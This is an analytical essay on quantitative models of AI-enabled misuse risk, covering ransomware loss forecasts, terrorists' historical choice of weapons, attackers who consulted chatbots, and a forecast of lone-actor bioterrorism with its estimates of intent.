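The paper works through the full calculation for ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. It starts from an estimated 700 ransomware affiliates and assumes that 200 of them are groups of about ten professionals. It then assumes that 40% of these groups attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, which leaves about ten groups.

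The researchers estimated the number of attempts in three ways. A group's working hours would allow about 150 a year, past attacks suggested 350, and the income a group needs to stay motivated suggested 400. They settled on 200. The break-in has nine uncertain steps, each with a 50–90% chance of success, which multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and, on average, $165,000 in ransom (a 30% chance of paying $550,000). The yearly loss is therefore

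10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million

The paper rounds the damage to $0.8 million per successful attack and, with 128 such attacks a year, gets an annual loss of $102 million. Four-fifths of that loss is the cost of recovery, which the criminals never receive.

The next table shows how Claude's most likely values for some of the terms change with AI.

| Term | No useful AI | AI of October 2025 | Saturated benchmarks |
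|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The paper's uplift multipliers compare average losses, so they can't be calculated from these most likely values. The researchers chart a multiplier for each scenario but advise against using the exact multipliers for decisions. Current AI raises the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur invoice fraud. Saturated AI raises losses well above the current level.

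One of the two exceptions is ransomware against large companies (revenues between $250 million and $1 billion). Current AI hardly changes the number of groups attacking them and modestly raises the number of successful attacks, but the expected loss falls. This is partly because Claude expected AI tools to mislead and hinder criminals, which would reduce the ransoms they collect.

The rest of the fall may be a statistical accident. For quantities such as the number of groups, the model calculates an average as

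*average* = (*lowest* + 4 × *most likely* + *highest*) / 6

If the lowest value is 1, the most likely 10 and the highest 40, the average is 13.5. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls by 26%, to 10. Claude often narrowed the ranges in this way, so the result is poor evidence that AI would make large companies safer.

### Which choices can change

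In the model's ransomware scenario, AI can change ten inputs: the number of groups, the number of attempts they make, five of the nine steps in the break-in, the chance that the victim pays, the size of the ransom and the recovery cost. The other four steps stay fixed because criminals already succeed at them at least 85% of the time.

However, they respond only to benchmark scores, not to one another. The number of groups depends on BountyBench. Whether the victim pays depends on Cybench, on the reasoning that scores on its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well criminals can encrypt files. The money that groups earn doesn't affect how many groups there are or how often they attack. If victims stopped paying altogether, the model would still have ten groups making 200 attempts each.

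The researchers linked the number of attempts to the chance of being paid when they estimated the baseline, but the finished model drops this link. Their baseline of 400 attempts assumes that a group needs about 12 ransoms a year, that roughly 10% of attempts succeed and that 30% of those victims pay. If only 15% paid, the same reasoning would give 800 attempts.

The human experts also considered motive. Some said that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting a gang to accept you, and that LockBit had asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. They wondered too whether groups would want to attack much more often if that drew attention, and found this hard to take into account. Their estimates therefore include some judgement about what criminals want, but nobody can separate it from their judgement about skill.

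Each scenario fixes the attackers' choice of target and their motive, usually money, and assumes that defenders do nothing new. A group that switches from large companies to small ones would count as a new attacker in the small-company scenario, but the model has no way to remove it from the large-company scenario. Displacement could therefore appear as growth in the forecast.

Other approaches give intent its own term. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper that sets out the method, mentions a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the chance that a capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. The formula doesn't make the chance of misuse any easier to estimate, but it requires forecasters to state a value for it.

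### An illustration: half as many victims pay

The missing link between income and attacks can matter more than AI's direct effect on any one term. Suppose the payment rate in the worked example halves, from 30% to 15% (illustrative figures that don't come from the paper).

| What the groups do | Groups | Attempts each | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change (30% pay) | 10 | 200 | $104 million |
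| Carry on as before | 10 | 200 | $94 million |
| Half of them quit | 5 | 200 | $47 million |
| All double their attempts | 10 | 400 | $188 million |

The model assumes that the groups carry on as before, in which case the loss falls by a tenth. If they respond, the loss could fall by more than half or rise by 80%.

The paper estimates that each member of a group makes perhaps $150,000 a year after costs, compared with about $30,000 for a cybersecurity professional in Russia. These figures suggest that even at half the payment rate, crime would pay about twice as much as the job, so few members would have a financial reason to quit. They couldn't easily double their attempts, because each one takes four or five days of somebody's work, but an AI system that did half of that work would let them do so without working more.

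### Can the events of 2026 test the model?

AI systems improved a lot after October 2025, so the saturated case is probably the better guide to late 2026. For that level of AI, the model implies more attackers, more successful break-ins and larger losses in most scenarios. The number of attacks rises most in amateur invoice fraud and in data theft by very small groups. The surge in reported break-ins in autumn 2026 is consistent with this.

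The model seems to have underestimated how much AI would increase the number of attempts per attacker. That number is not the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios, because Claude expected the risk of detection and a shortage of infrastructure to limit attackers. But the hackers caught in Seoul attacked far more often once they had AI agents, though this is a single case and may be an extreme one.

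Testing the predicted losses is much harder. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no change, the model is clearly wrong. But they concede that very little data links actual harm to AI. Most of the scenarios are also narrow. Doubling the 128 attacks in the worked example would add about 32 victims a quarter, too few to notice among the more than 2,800 that gangs claim.

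The ranges are also too wide for actual losses to disprove them. With current AI, Claude's 90% range for the yearly loss from small-company ransomware runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The model also compares a world in which no attacker benefits from AI with one in which all attackers use it fully, and 2026 matched neither. The model's individual terms are easier to check than the total. For example, researchers can use leaked chats and court records to see how often a group attacked before and after it began using AI.

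### Should a risk assessment leave motive out?

A developer can also avoid the problem by describing only what attackers are able to do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a standard description of the attackers a safety test is meant to represent. It is mainly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a developer can't recall such a model after release. Zhang read the safety policies of 12 AI developers and found that many used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, so two companies could each test for a "low-skilled" attacker and mean quite different people.

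The taxonomy has six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five levels, and a profile gives one level for each attribute. One of Zhang's two examples is a microbiologist with graduate training who works alone in a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and spends one to six months on the plan.

Zhang's taxonomy leaves out motive because each attribute had to be a capacity that would help someone cause harm with AI. Zhang doesn't separately argue for the omission. Both examples still mention a motive. The microbiologist is "radicalized", and the second example is a criminal group that wants money. Without the word "radicalized", the first profile would also fit many harmless graduate students. The time attribute also implies motive, since someone who works on an attack for six months must strongly want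 to carry it out.

Leaving out the attacker's motive makes sense when designing a test. Testers can use the microbiologist's profile to decide to recruit trained biologists instead of undergraduates, and to give them planning tasks instead of factual questions. Knowing why the attacker wants to do harm wouldn't change either decision.

Another, broader reason to leave motive out is that intent is hard to observe and can change faster than safeguards. A war, a new extremist movement or a wave of imitation could multiply the number of would-be attackers within months, while an open-weight model stays available for years. A developer deciding whether to release one therefore has reason to consider what people could do with it if they later had a motive.

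This is a good reason not to rely on a low estimate of intent, but it doesn't justify omitting the estimate. Anyone calculating expected harm needs a value for the intent rate, and leaving it out usually means tacitly assuming that it will stay the same. It would be more honest to give a wide range. For crimes committed for money, intent is also easier to estimate than this argument implies, because it depends partly on profit, which can be roughly gauged from payment rates and the price of stolen access. For attacks meant to kill large numbers of people, there is no comparable market to observe and underestimating intent could be disastrous, so the case for planning around capability alone is much stronger.

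## Terrorists' choice of weapons, from Aum Shinrikyo to attackers who used chatbots

No market shows how attractive mass killing is to terrorists, so the best evidence on their motives is which weapons they chose, which they tried and abandoned, and how they reacted when one kind of attack became harder. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) defines terrorism as the use or threat of violence by individuals or subnational groups to pursue political goals by frightening a large audience beyond the immediate victims. A weapon that kills as many people as possible is not an obvious choice for most such goals.

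### Aum Shinrikyo: ability as the limit

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill as many people as possible, and it ran the largest biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the programme from interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the group. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, nobody seems to have questioned these former leaders in detail about biological weapons before. The Japanese authorities had been more interested in the group's chemical weapons, which had killed people.

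Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. Asahara first taught that his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the group's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections.

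By then the inner circle had secretly disposed of the body of a follower who drowned by accident, murdered a friend of his who tried to leave, and later murdered a lawyer with his wife and baby. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for anyone to back out. The intent to commit mass murder therefore developed over several years among about a dozen people, and a survey of the group's members in 1986 would probably not have found it.

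In 1990 and 1993, Aum released what it hoped were biological weapons in and around Tokyo, near targets that included the parliament and the imperial palace. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice the 1990 attacks. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral work in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria, and the group probably never had a harmful agent to release. Bleek argues that even if it had obtained one, it would probably have failed at a later stage.

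Ability was plainly the limit here. The group had money, scientists, time and a leader who wanted mass death, and it tried repeatedly. In the decision inequality, Asahara placed enormous value on success, but the chance of success was close to zero.

The group had been working on chemical weapons at the same time, and these eventually replaced the biological ones. Danzig argues in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes hands-on experience, whereas chemical weapons are familiar work for a trained chemist. On 20 March 1995, members of Aum released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people according to Transformer, or about a dozen in older accounts, and injured more than a thousand. It could have killed hundreds had the group followed its original plan. Even so, Tucker (2016), in *Toxic Terror*, judges that a conventional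 bombing would probably have killed more people.

Aum's biological weapons work failed partly for reasons peculiar to the group. Its members also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and they tended to lose interest in projects that became technically difficult. Bleek attributes the failures as much to this bungling as to the difficulty of the task. An AI system might have supplied some of the missing expertise, but it could not have corrected Asahara's impatience or his unwillingness to hear bad news.

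### Why most groups use bombs and guns

Few groups have wanted to carry out mass killing, as Aum did. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, told a meeting in 1975 that terrorists wanted a large audience rather than a large death toll, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). RAND's *Nuclear Terror* (2007) attributes this restraint in the 1970s to terrorists' fear that indiscriminate killing would damage their image, split their groups, alienate the people they claimed to represent and provoke a crackdown they might not survive.

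The casualty figures fit this description. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reproduces US State Department counts of transnational attacks, which involve more than one country. In the 1970s, 4,092 attacks caused 2,783 deaths, or about 0.7 deaths per attack. Many of the attacks must have killed nobody, although explosives and automatic weapons were available throughout.

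According to RAND, this restraint weakened from the 1980s, and by the 1990s its researchers were writing about a "new terrorism" of religious fanatics who wanted to kill many people. The evidence for this change is mixed. Sandler reports that after the Cold War an attack was 17 percentage points more likely to kill or injure someone. But the 1990s totals in the same State Department figures (3,827 attacks and 2,490 deaths) still come to about 0.65 deaths per attack. The average death toll stayed about the same until 11 September 2001, when attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

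The September 11 hijackers didn't use chemical or biological weapons, and neither did the attackers in most other attacks with very high death tolls.

| Attack | Weapon | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | sarin | 14 |
| Letters to American media and politicians, 2001 | anthrax | 5 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | bomb | 168 |
| Madrid trains, 2004 | bombs | 193 |
| Mumbai, 2008 | bombs and guns | 175 |
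| Paris, 2015 | bombs and guns | 130 |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the last four are among the worst of many thousands of conventional attacks, while there have been very few chemical or biological ones. But a group deciding how to kill a hundred people would know of many successful attacks with bombs and guns and hardly any with other weapons. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that bombings made up over half of all transnational attacks between 1968 and 2021. Bombs can also be very cheap. Sandler cites an estimate that the 1993 World Trade Center bomb cost $400 and did $550 million of damage.

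Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, makes the same argument about biological weapons from interviews with people who have worked in laboratories for decades. They said such weapons are rare partly because they are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and can't vaccinate his own side without revealing the plan. For almost any practical aim, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable.

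The evidence on the largest jihadist groups is compatible with this. Al-Qaeda's biological work before 2001 centred on anthrax, and Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria. Neither anthrax nor a chemical agent normally spreads from person to person, so the attacker keeps some control over who is harmed. The groups may have wanted that control, or they may have settled for whatever they could get.

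Olvera's argument is strongest for groups with a territory, a constituency or a demand. It is weak for someone like Asahara, for whom a weapon that kills indiscriminately would have been an advantage. Parts of the argument apply only to contagious diseases.

Olvera adds that AI helps with bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks as well as with biology, so it hasn't yet changed which weapon makes the most sense. This is a good reason to doubt that attackers will switch to biological weapons. But if AI made every method easier by the same proportion, the number of attacks could rise even though the ranking of weapons stayed the same.

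The rarity of biological attacks is hard to interpret without knowing how many people could carry one out. Two of Olvera's experts made rough estimates for the United States that differ about a hundredfold. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated between 6,000 and 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many with private companies included. Michael Montague, who allowed for more practical obstacles, estimated 40 to 70 in universities. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. If 10,000 Americans had the ability throughout that time, hardly any of them can have wanted to use it, but if only 50 had it, so few attacks would be unsurprising even if the wish were much more common.

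### Airport metal detectors and the switch to other attacks

Terrorists' choice of weapons is easier to study when a government suddenly makes one kind of attack harder. On 5 January 1973, American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors, and airports in other countries soon did the same. Until then there had been more than 16 hijackings per quarter worldwide.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988 to find out whether would-be hijackers gave up or did something else. Their method, vector autoregression with intervention analysis, has one equation for each type of attack. Each equation predicts this quarter's number from the recent numbers of every type, plus a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when a policy begins. With only two types of attack and one earlier quarter,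 the equation for other hostage-takings would be

*K*ₜ = *a* + *b* · *K*ₜ₋₁ + *c* · *H*ₜ₋₁ + *d* · *M*ₜ + *error*

where *K* is the number of kidnappings and other hostage-takings, *H* is the number of hijackings and *M* is 0 before the metal detectors and 1 afterwards. The coefficient *d* is the immediate change in *K* that coincides with the detectors, after allowing for the usual ups and downs of both types.

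Sandler reports that the detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings, almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds and 7 more assassinations per quarter. Together, these figures imply about five more attacks per quarter, but the detectors also coincided with fewer threats and fewer incidents involving diplomats, and each estimate is uncertain. The evidence for a large shift between methods is stronger than the evidence for any change in the total number of attacks.

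A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, which pooled five studies of airport security, reached a similar result. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government guide to what works against crime, hijackings fell by about 6 per period and other attacks rose by about 7, and the combined change was not statistically significant. The review is weaker confirmation than it seems, because four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988 and so covered many of the same events.

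Some of the fall in hijackings may also be due to a February 1973 agreement in which the United States and Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers, promised to prosecute hijackers or return them. Kidnappings might have risen in the 1970s anyway, and there is no group of unaffected attacks to compare with, as there was for Kias and other cars. *Testing a Rational Choice Model* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) instead estimated how the risk of a new hijacking attempt changed over time. It too found that attempts became less likely once passengers had to pass metal detectors and police at checkpoints.

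After the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the protected buildings increased. In 1984 Congress allowed sentences of up to life imprisonment for taking Americans hostage anywhere in the world, but the harsher punishment had no detectable effect on attacks against American targets. Sandler points out that most attackers were abroad and unlikely to face an American court, and that some expected to die anyway.

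These results suggest that terrorists respond to difficulty, since they did less hijacking when it became harder. But if the total number of attacks really was about the same afterwards, difficulty determined which method they used, while something else, probably the number of active terrorists and their resources, determined how many attacks there were. By the same logic, an AI system that made one method easier would mostly lead attackers to switch to it from other methods.

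Deaths could rise sharply even if the number of attacks stayed constant. Kidnappings in the 1970s killed and injured more people than hijackings, so even this displacement made the average attack worse. The increase would be far larger if attackers switched from a bomb that kills ten people to a weapon that kills thousands. Such a switch is more likely if both weapons serve the same purpose. Hijackings and kidnappings could both bring ransoms, prisoner releases and weeks of publicity, whereas an epidemic would give a hostage-taker nothing to negotiate with.

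### The Lugar survey, two decades later

After the Tokyo attack and September 11, many American officials and academics expected terrorists to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons soon. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes predictions of a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. It also criticises opinion surveys by Senator Richard Lugar and the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman for relying on supposedly well-informed people.

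The best-known survey is *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). Senator Lugar's office sent questions to 132 experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied, including former ministers, generals, weapons inspectors and academics.

| Attack somewhere in the world | Median estimate, 5 years | Median estimate, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, by terrorists or a government | 10% | 20% |
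| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% | 20% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 15% |
| Radiological attack ("dirty bomb") by terrorists | 25% | 40% |

Lugar combined the experts' separate answers and wrote that they suggested a risk of some such attack "as high as 50%" within five years, rising to as much as 70% over ten. Later writers often report the 50% as the experts' own estimate, but the experts were not asked for a combined risk. Treating the four median risks as independent gives similar figures, 48% and 67%, though Lugar cautioned that they were not independent. If the same circumstances would make all four attacks more likely, the combined risk is lower. With these medians, the five-year risk could be as low as 25%, the figure for a dirty bomb alone.

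None of the four happened within five or ten years. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) notes that none had happened by the time it was written. The questions about biological and chemical attacks leave some room for argument, because they specify a "major" attack with "numerous fatalities" but give no number. For example, insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths.

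One period without an attack doesn't prove the experts' estimates wrong. If the risk was 50% over five years, there was a 50% chance of no attack in that time, and if it was 70% over ten years, there was a 30% chance. The record is harder to reconcile with the estimates if the same level of risk is assumed to have continued until 2024, because the chance of 19 years without an attack would then be only 7–10%. However, the experts weren't asked to look that far ahead, and the risk may have changed.

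The survey also had flaws that would have pushed the estimates up. Lugar chose respondents he knew or respected, and the survey was meant to win support for controlling these weapons. Almost four-fifths of the respondents thought their own country spent too little on this, and none thought it spent too much. Booker and colleagues found unusually many answers in the 50–59% range, which some people may have chosen because they didn't know. The medians for chemical attacks are also odd. If they were the same for five and ten years, the typical respondent apparently saw no additional risk in the second five years.

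Lugar openly stated the most doubtful assumption, that terrorists would use such weapons if they had the opportunity. The survey included questions about how terrorists might get a nuclear weapon, and whether they were more likely to acquire one or build one. None of its 14 questions about threats covered how many groups wanted one, or what they would gain by using it instead of a conventional bomb. Sandler had noted two years earlier that many terrorism experts thought conventional attacks deserved more attention.

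The lack of a nuclear attack, though, doesn't show that terrorists had no motive, since it is very doubtful that any group ever had the opportunity. Programmes to secure weapons and materials, including the one Lugar had helped to create, may have prevented it. The dirty bomb is a better test of whether opportunity leads to an attack. The experts rated it the most likely attack, presumably because the materials are easier to get, and it didn't happen either. That suggests that opportunity alone is not enough, though it is uncertain how many groups could have obtained the materials.

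### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Attackers who have used chatbots have so far mostly asked about familiar weapons. On 1 January 2025 a serving American special forces soldier shot himself and blew up a rented Tesla outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven bystanders had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and firearms while preparing. In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI said he had consulted an AI chat program about explosives, and that another man had supplied him with chemicals.

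Neither account suggests that a chatbot gave the attacker the idea. Both men chose explosives, as attackers had done for decades before chatbots existed, and neither attack killed anyone except the attacker. AI may have saved them some research, but it is unclear whether either attack would have turned out differently without it, because the soldier had military training and the other man had a knowledgeable accomplice.

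In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by shooting them, which again is a method that needs no chatbot. OpenAI said afterwards that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content. The case raises a different possibility, that long conversations with a chatbot could strengthen or weaken somebody's wish to kill. The ban shows that the company had noticed something alarming, but not that the conversations contributed to the attacker's decision.

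Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they are not a representative sample. Police learn about an attacker's chats by searching his devices after an attack, so they rarely find out about people who asked a chatbot for help and then gave up. The number of known cases will also grow just because more people use chatbots. Showing that AI had changed the *offending rate* would require evidence that the total number of attacks had risen, or that attackers had started succeeding with methods at which people like them used to fail.

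### The case that difficulty has held attackers back

Contrary to Olvera, Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has limited extremists' mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. Anyone can want to cause mass harm, but planning and carrying out an attack takes knowledge. Manuals and scientific papers have always circulated, and nearly half of lone attackers consult them, but readers can't learn from a manual why something has gone wrong. Klempner argues that they can learn this from an AI model, which can also act as the partner or mentor that isolated people lack. In one study of lone actors involved in terrorist plots and attacks between 1990 and 2012, 52.9% were socially isolated.

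Aum supports this argument because it had plenty of motivation and still failed. Other failed attempts support it too. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism* quotes a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, which says that lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks but had little success because such attacks are difficult. Each attempt is evidence that somebody was willing, but a count of successful attacks leaves these people out.

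Klempner's most specific claim concerns persistence. Each time the effort that a plot requires doubles, about half of the would-be attackers drop out. If *N*₀ people would persist with a plot that takes effort *E*₀, the number who persist with one that takes effort *E* is therefore

*N* = *N*₀ × *E*₀ / *E*

because every doubling of *E* halves *N*. Suppose 80 people would see a plot through if it took one month. Only ten would do so if it took eight months. If an AI system cut the work from eight months to two, the number would rise to 40, without anybody becoming more hateful.

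Klempner gives no figures for this rule, and it is unlikely to hold exactly for every kind of attack. Some people have a fixed deadline or a short temper, and would give up on a two-month plot as surely as on an eight-month one. Klempner also works for Alice, which sells AI safety services and so has a commercial interest in the danger. But the general idea that more people finish an easy task than a hard one fits the evidence from car theft and sexual deepfakes.

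The rule also gives Olvera's argument some support. If a bombing takes one month, the two-month plot is still twice as much work. People who would be satisfied with a bombing have no reason to switch, so the additional attackers must be people who want something only the harder weapon can give them. Neither Klempner nor Olvera estimates how many such people there are.

Terrorists' choice of weapons can't show on its own whether motivation is the bottleneck, because past failures deter groups from weapons they might otherwise use. After Aum's biological attacks failed, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Later groups could see that a rich organisation with its own scientists had tried for years without harming anyone with biological weapons. If a group dismissed biological weapons for this reason, its choice of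 weapons would not reveal that it had ever wanted them.

Terrorists' interest in a weapon can depend partly on how easy they think it is to make. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later recovered from an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then one of the group's leaders, wrote that they had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how simply they could be made. Low interest in the past is therefore a poor guide to interest after AI has made these weapons easier to make, or after enough people have come to believe that it has. Publicity about chatbots' abilities could increase the number of attempts before chatbots can do much to help them succeed.

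## A forecast of lone-actor bioterrorism and its estimate of intent

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, estimates how many people would try to make a biological weapon, which Klempner and Olvera do not. The estimate is one term in a forecast of epidemics that individuals or very small groups start on purpose. Righetti puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% today and at about 1%, before any safeguards, if AI systems could coach science graduates through making a virus and planning an attack.

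### Six terms, three groups

For each group of people, the model multiplies five numbers:

*epidemics per year* = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E*

- *A* is the number of people in the group who could afford the equipment;
- *L* is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, given how long they would keep trying;
- *O* is the share of those who could also manage the practical side, such as getting supplies and escaping notice;
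- *R* is the *intent rate*, the share who in a given year would spend at least a month trying to make a virus as a weapon;
- *E* is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people.

A sixth term, *D*, is the average number of deaths in such an epidemic, about 2.5 million. In the expected-harm formula, *A*, *L* and *O* together correspond to the number of people able to commit the act.

The table gives the rounded values from Righetti's summary. Where a cell has two values, the second is for the scenario with AI help.

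| Term | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (*L*) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get through (*O*) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Intent rate per million a year (*R*) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release becomes an epidemic (*E*) | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Righetti's summary labels the third row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the main text uses these numbers as the share who get through. The label must be a mistake. If it were right, the estimate of today's risk would barely change, but the estimate of the risk with AI would rise to about 2.4%.

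The number of people is the easiest term to estimate. About 2,600 Americans a year earn a PhD that involves relevant laboratory work. Righetti counts 16 years of these graduates, assumes that 60% could afford the equipment, and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. That gives 87,000, which Righetti raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

Experts disagree far more about *L*, which depends largely on patience. This model also includes Klempner's rule that half of would-be attackers drop out whenever the effort doubles. Of those who would work for a month, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. Righetti derived these shares partly from subjective readings of past plots, then checked them against data on diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.

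In a survey that Righetti uses, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. The few people who would last a year would account for 63% of the successes. To create many new attackers, an AI system would therefore have to speed up the work enough for people who would give up within six months to succeed before they quit.

The AI scenario assumes that a controlled trial finds AI raises the share of science graduates who succeed within three months by ten percentage points, and that a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. *O* stays the same because Righetti expects the lower natural ability of the people AI newly enables to offset the better planning.

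### How many people could do it today?

Multiplying the first three rows gives about 20,000 able PhDs worldwide, 66,000 science graduates and 66,000 others. The two American counts in Olvera's article, which differ about a hundredfold, show how uncertain such figures are.

Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 faculty and doctoral students in American university biology. He assumed that three-quarters have a basic skill, that 20–30% of those have access to the equipment, and that a third of the remainder could work out the method from published papers. He arrived at 6,000 to 10,000 people, but multiplying his three shares gives 5,000 to 7,500. Michael Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including those in industry. He assumed that one in ten have the know-how for a late step, that one in ten of those have the equipment, and that one in a hundred of the remainder have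 long, unsupervised access to a laboratory, which left 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard that late step is and whether anyone would notice a colleague working at night.

Montague multiplies as if the three conditions were independent, but people with rare know-how probably tend to work in laboratories that have the right equipment, so the true number could be much higher than 70. Righetti's figures imply about 5,700 able PhDs in the United States, close to Sharkey's count. If Montague is right instead, PhDs contribute almost nothing to today's risk, and AI could add far more to the number of able people than it does in the model.

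### Four ways to estimate intent

Righetti says that almost all the experts interviewed thought the wish to cause an epidemic was exceptionally rare. Estimating how rare is much harder, and the four methods give very different results.

| Method | Attempts per million people a year | Righetti treats it as |
|---|---|---|
| Past attempts to get unconventional weapons | about 0.01 | an estimate for science graduates |
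| Other rare kinds of violence | about 0.1 | an estimate |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | a lower bound |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | 1 to 100 for PhDs, 0.01 to 100 for science graduates | an upper bound |

For the first method, Righetti used a database with 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which people sought biological agents other than toxins. At least half of those whose education is known had a degree. Dividing half of the cases, 6.5, by 21 million graduates and 30 years gives about 0.01 cases per million graduates per year. Most of these people probably didn't want an epidemic, but the database also misses some attempts, and Righetti assumes that these errors roughly cancel. Rose Hadshar made a stricter count by asking which past attackers would have chosen a pandemic agent if they could have made one, and found about 2.5 cases since 1970, or 0.002 per million.

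The second method compares epidemic terrorism with plots to assassinate American presidents. There have been 32 known plots since the Second World War, in a country that had about 175 million adults on average. That is one plot per 400 million person-years, as the appendix says, or 0.0025 per million person-years. The main text instead gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, which appears to be a serious error and leads to its figure of about 0.1 per million.

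This may change the result a lot. The final rate for science graduates, 0.03, is about the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1. If Righetti chose it that way, using 0.0025 instead of 0.1 would cut it to 0.005, a sixth of the published value.

The intent rate of 0.03 also looks high compared with the rates of other crimes. The appendix cites 158 public mass shootings in the United States from 1976 to 2018, about 0.015 per million adults a year. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, yet the model's intent rate for science graduates is twice the rate of public mass shootings. The comparison is a little unfair, because the shootings were all carried out, while the intent rate includes anyone who spends a month working on a virus and then gives up.

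The third method estimates how many Americans hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist beliefs that could justify an epidemic, then how many hold them in an extreme form. It multiplies that number by the rate at which people with other extreme beliefs, such as jihadists and far-right extremists, act violently, and by the share of violent actors who would choose a pandemic. The median estimate is one attempt in ten years among 210 million adults, or 0.0005 per million adults a year. Righetti calls this a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out people who kill without an ideology.

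The survey suggests the opposite, but some respondents seem to have misread the question. Two gave answers that implied a rate of one person in a thousand, which would mean 150 biology PhDs a year working on a pandemic weapon.

Righetti gives the first two methods more weight than the survey and settles on 0.3 per million for PhDs, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. The 90% ranges for the first two groups each span a factor of 100, from 0.03 to 3 for PhDs. But the appendix ends with a different overall figure of one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, a thirtieth of the main text's rate for science graduates.

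### Attempts that nobody records

A low count of known attempts may mean that few people try, or that few are caught and publicised. Police don't have to report every plot they stop, and someone who gives up after six weeks may leave no trace. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a poison involved in about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists felt strongly that more than ten people a year had the intention. If they are right, about 97% of cases are missing from public records.

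The model seems consistent with the historical record only if cases are under-recorded on about that scale. Its intent rates, applied to everyone in the three groups regardless of ability, imply that about 2.6 people a year work for a month or more on an epidemic weapon, or nearly 80 over 30 years. Hadshar found two or three plausible cases in more than 50 years.

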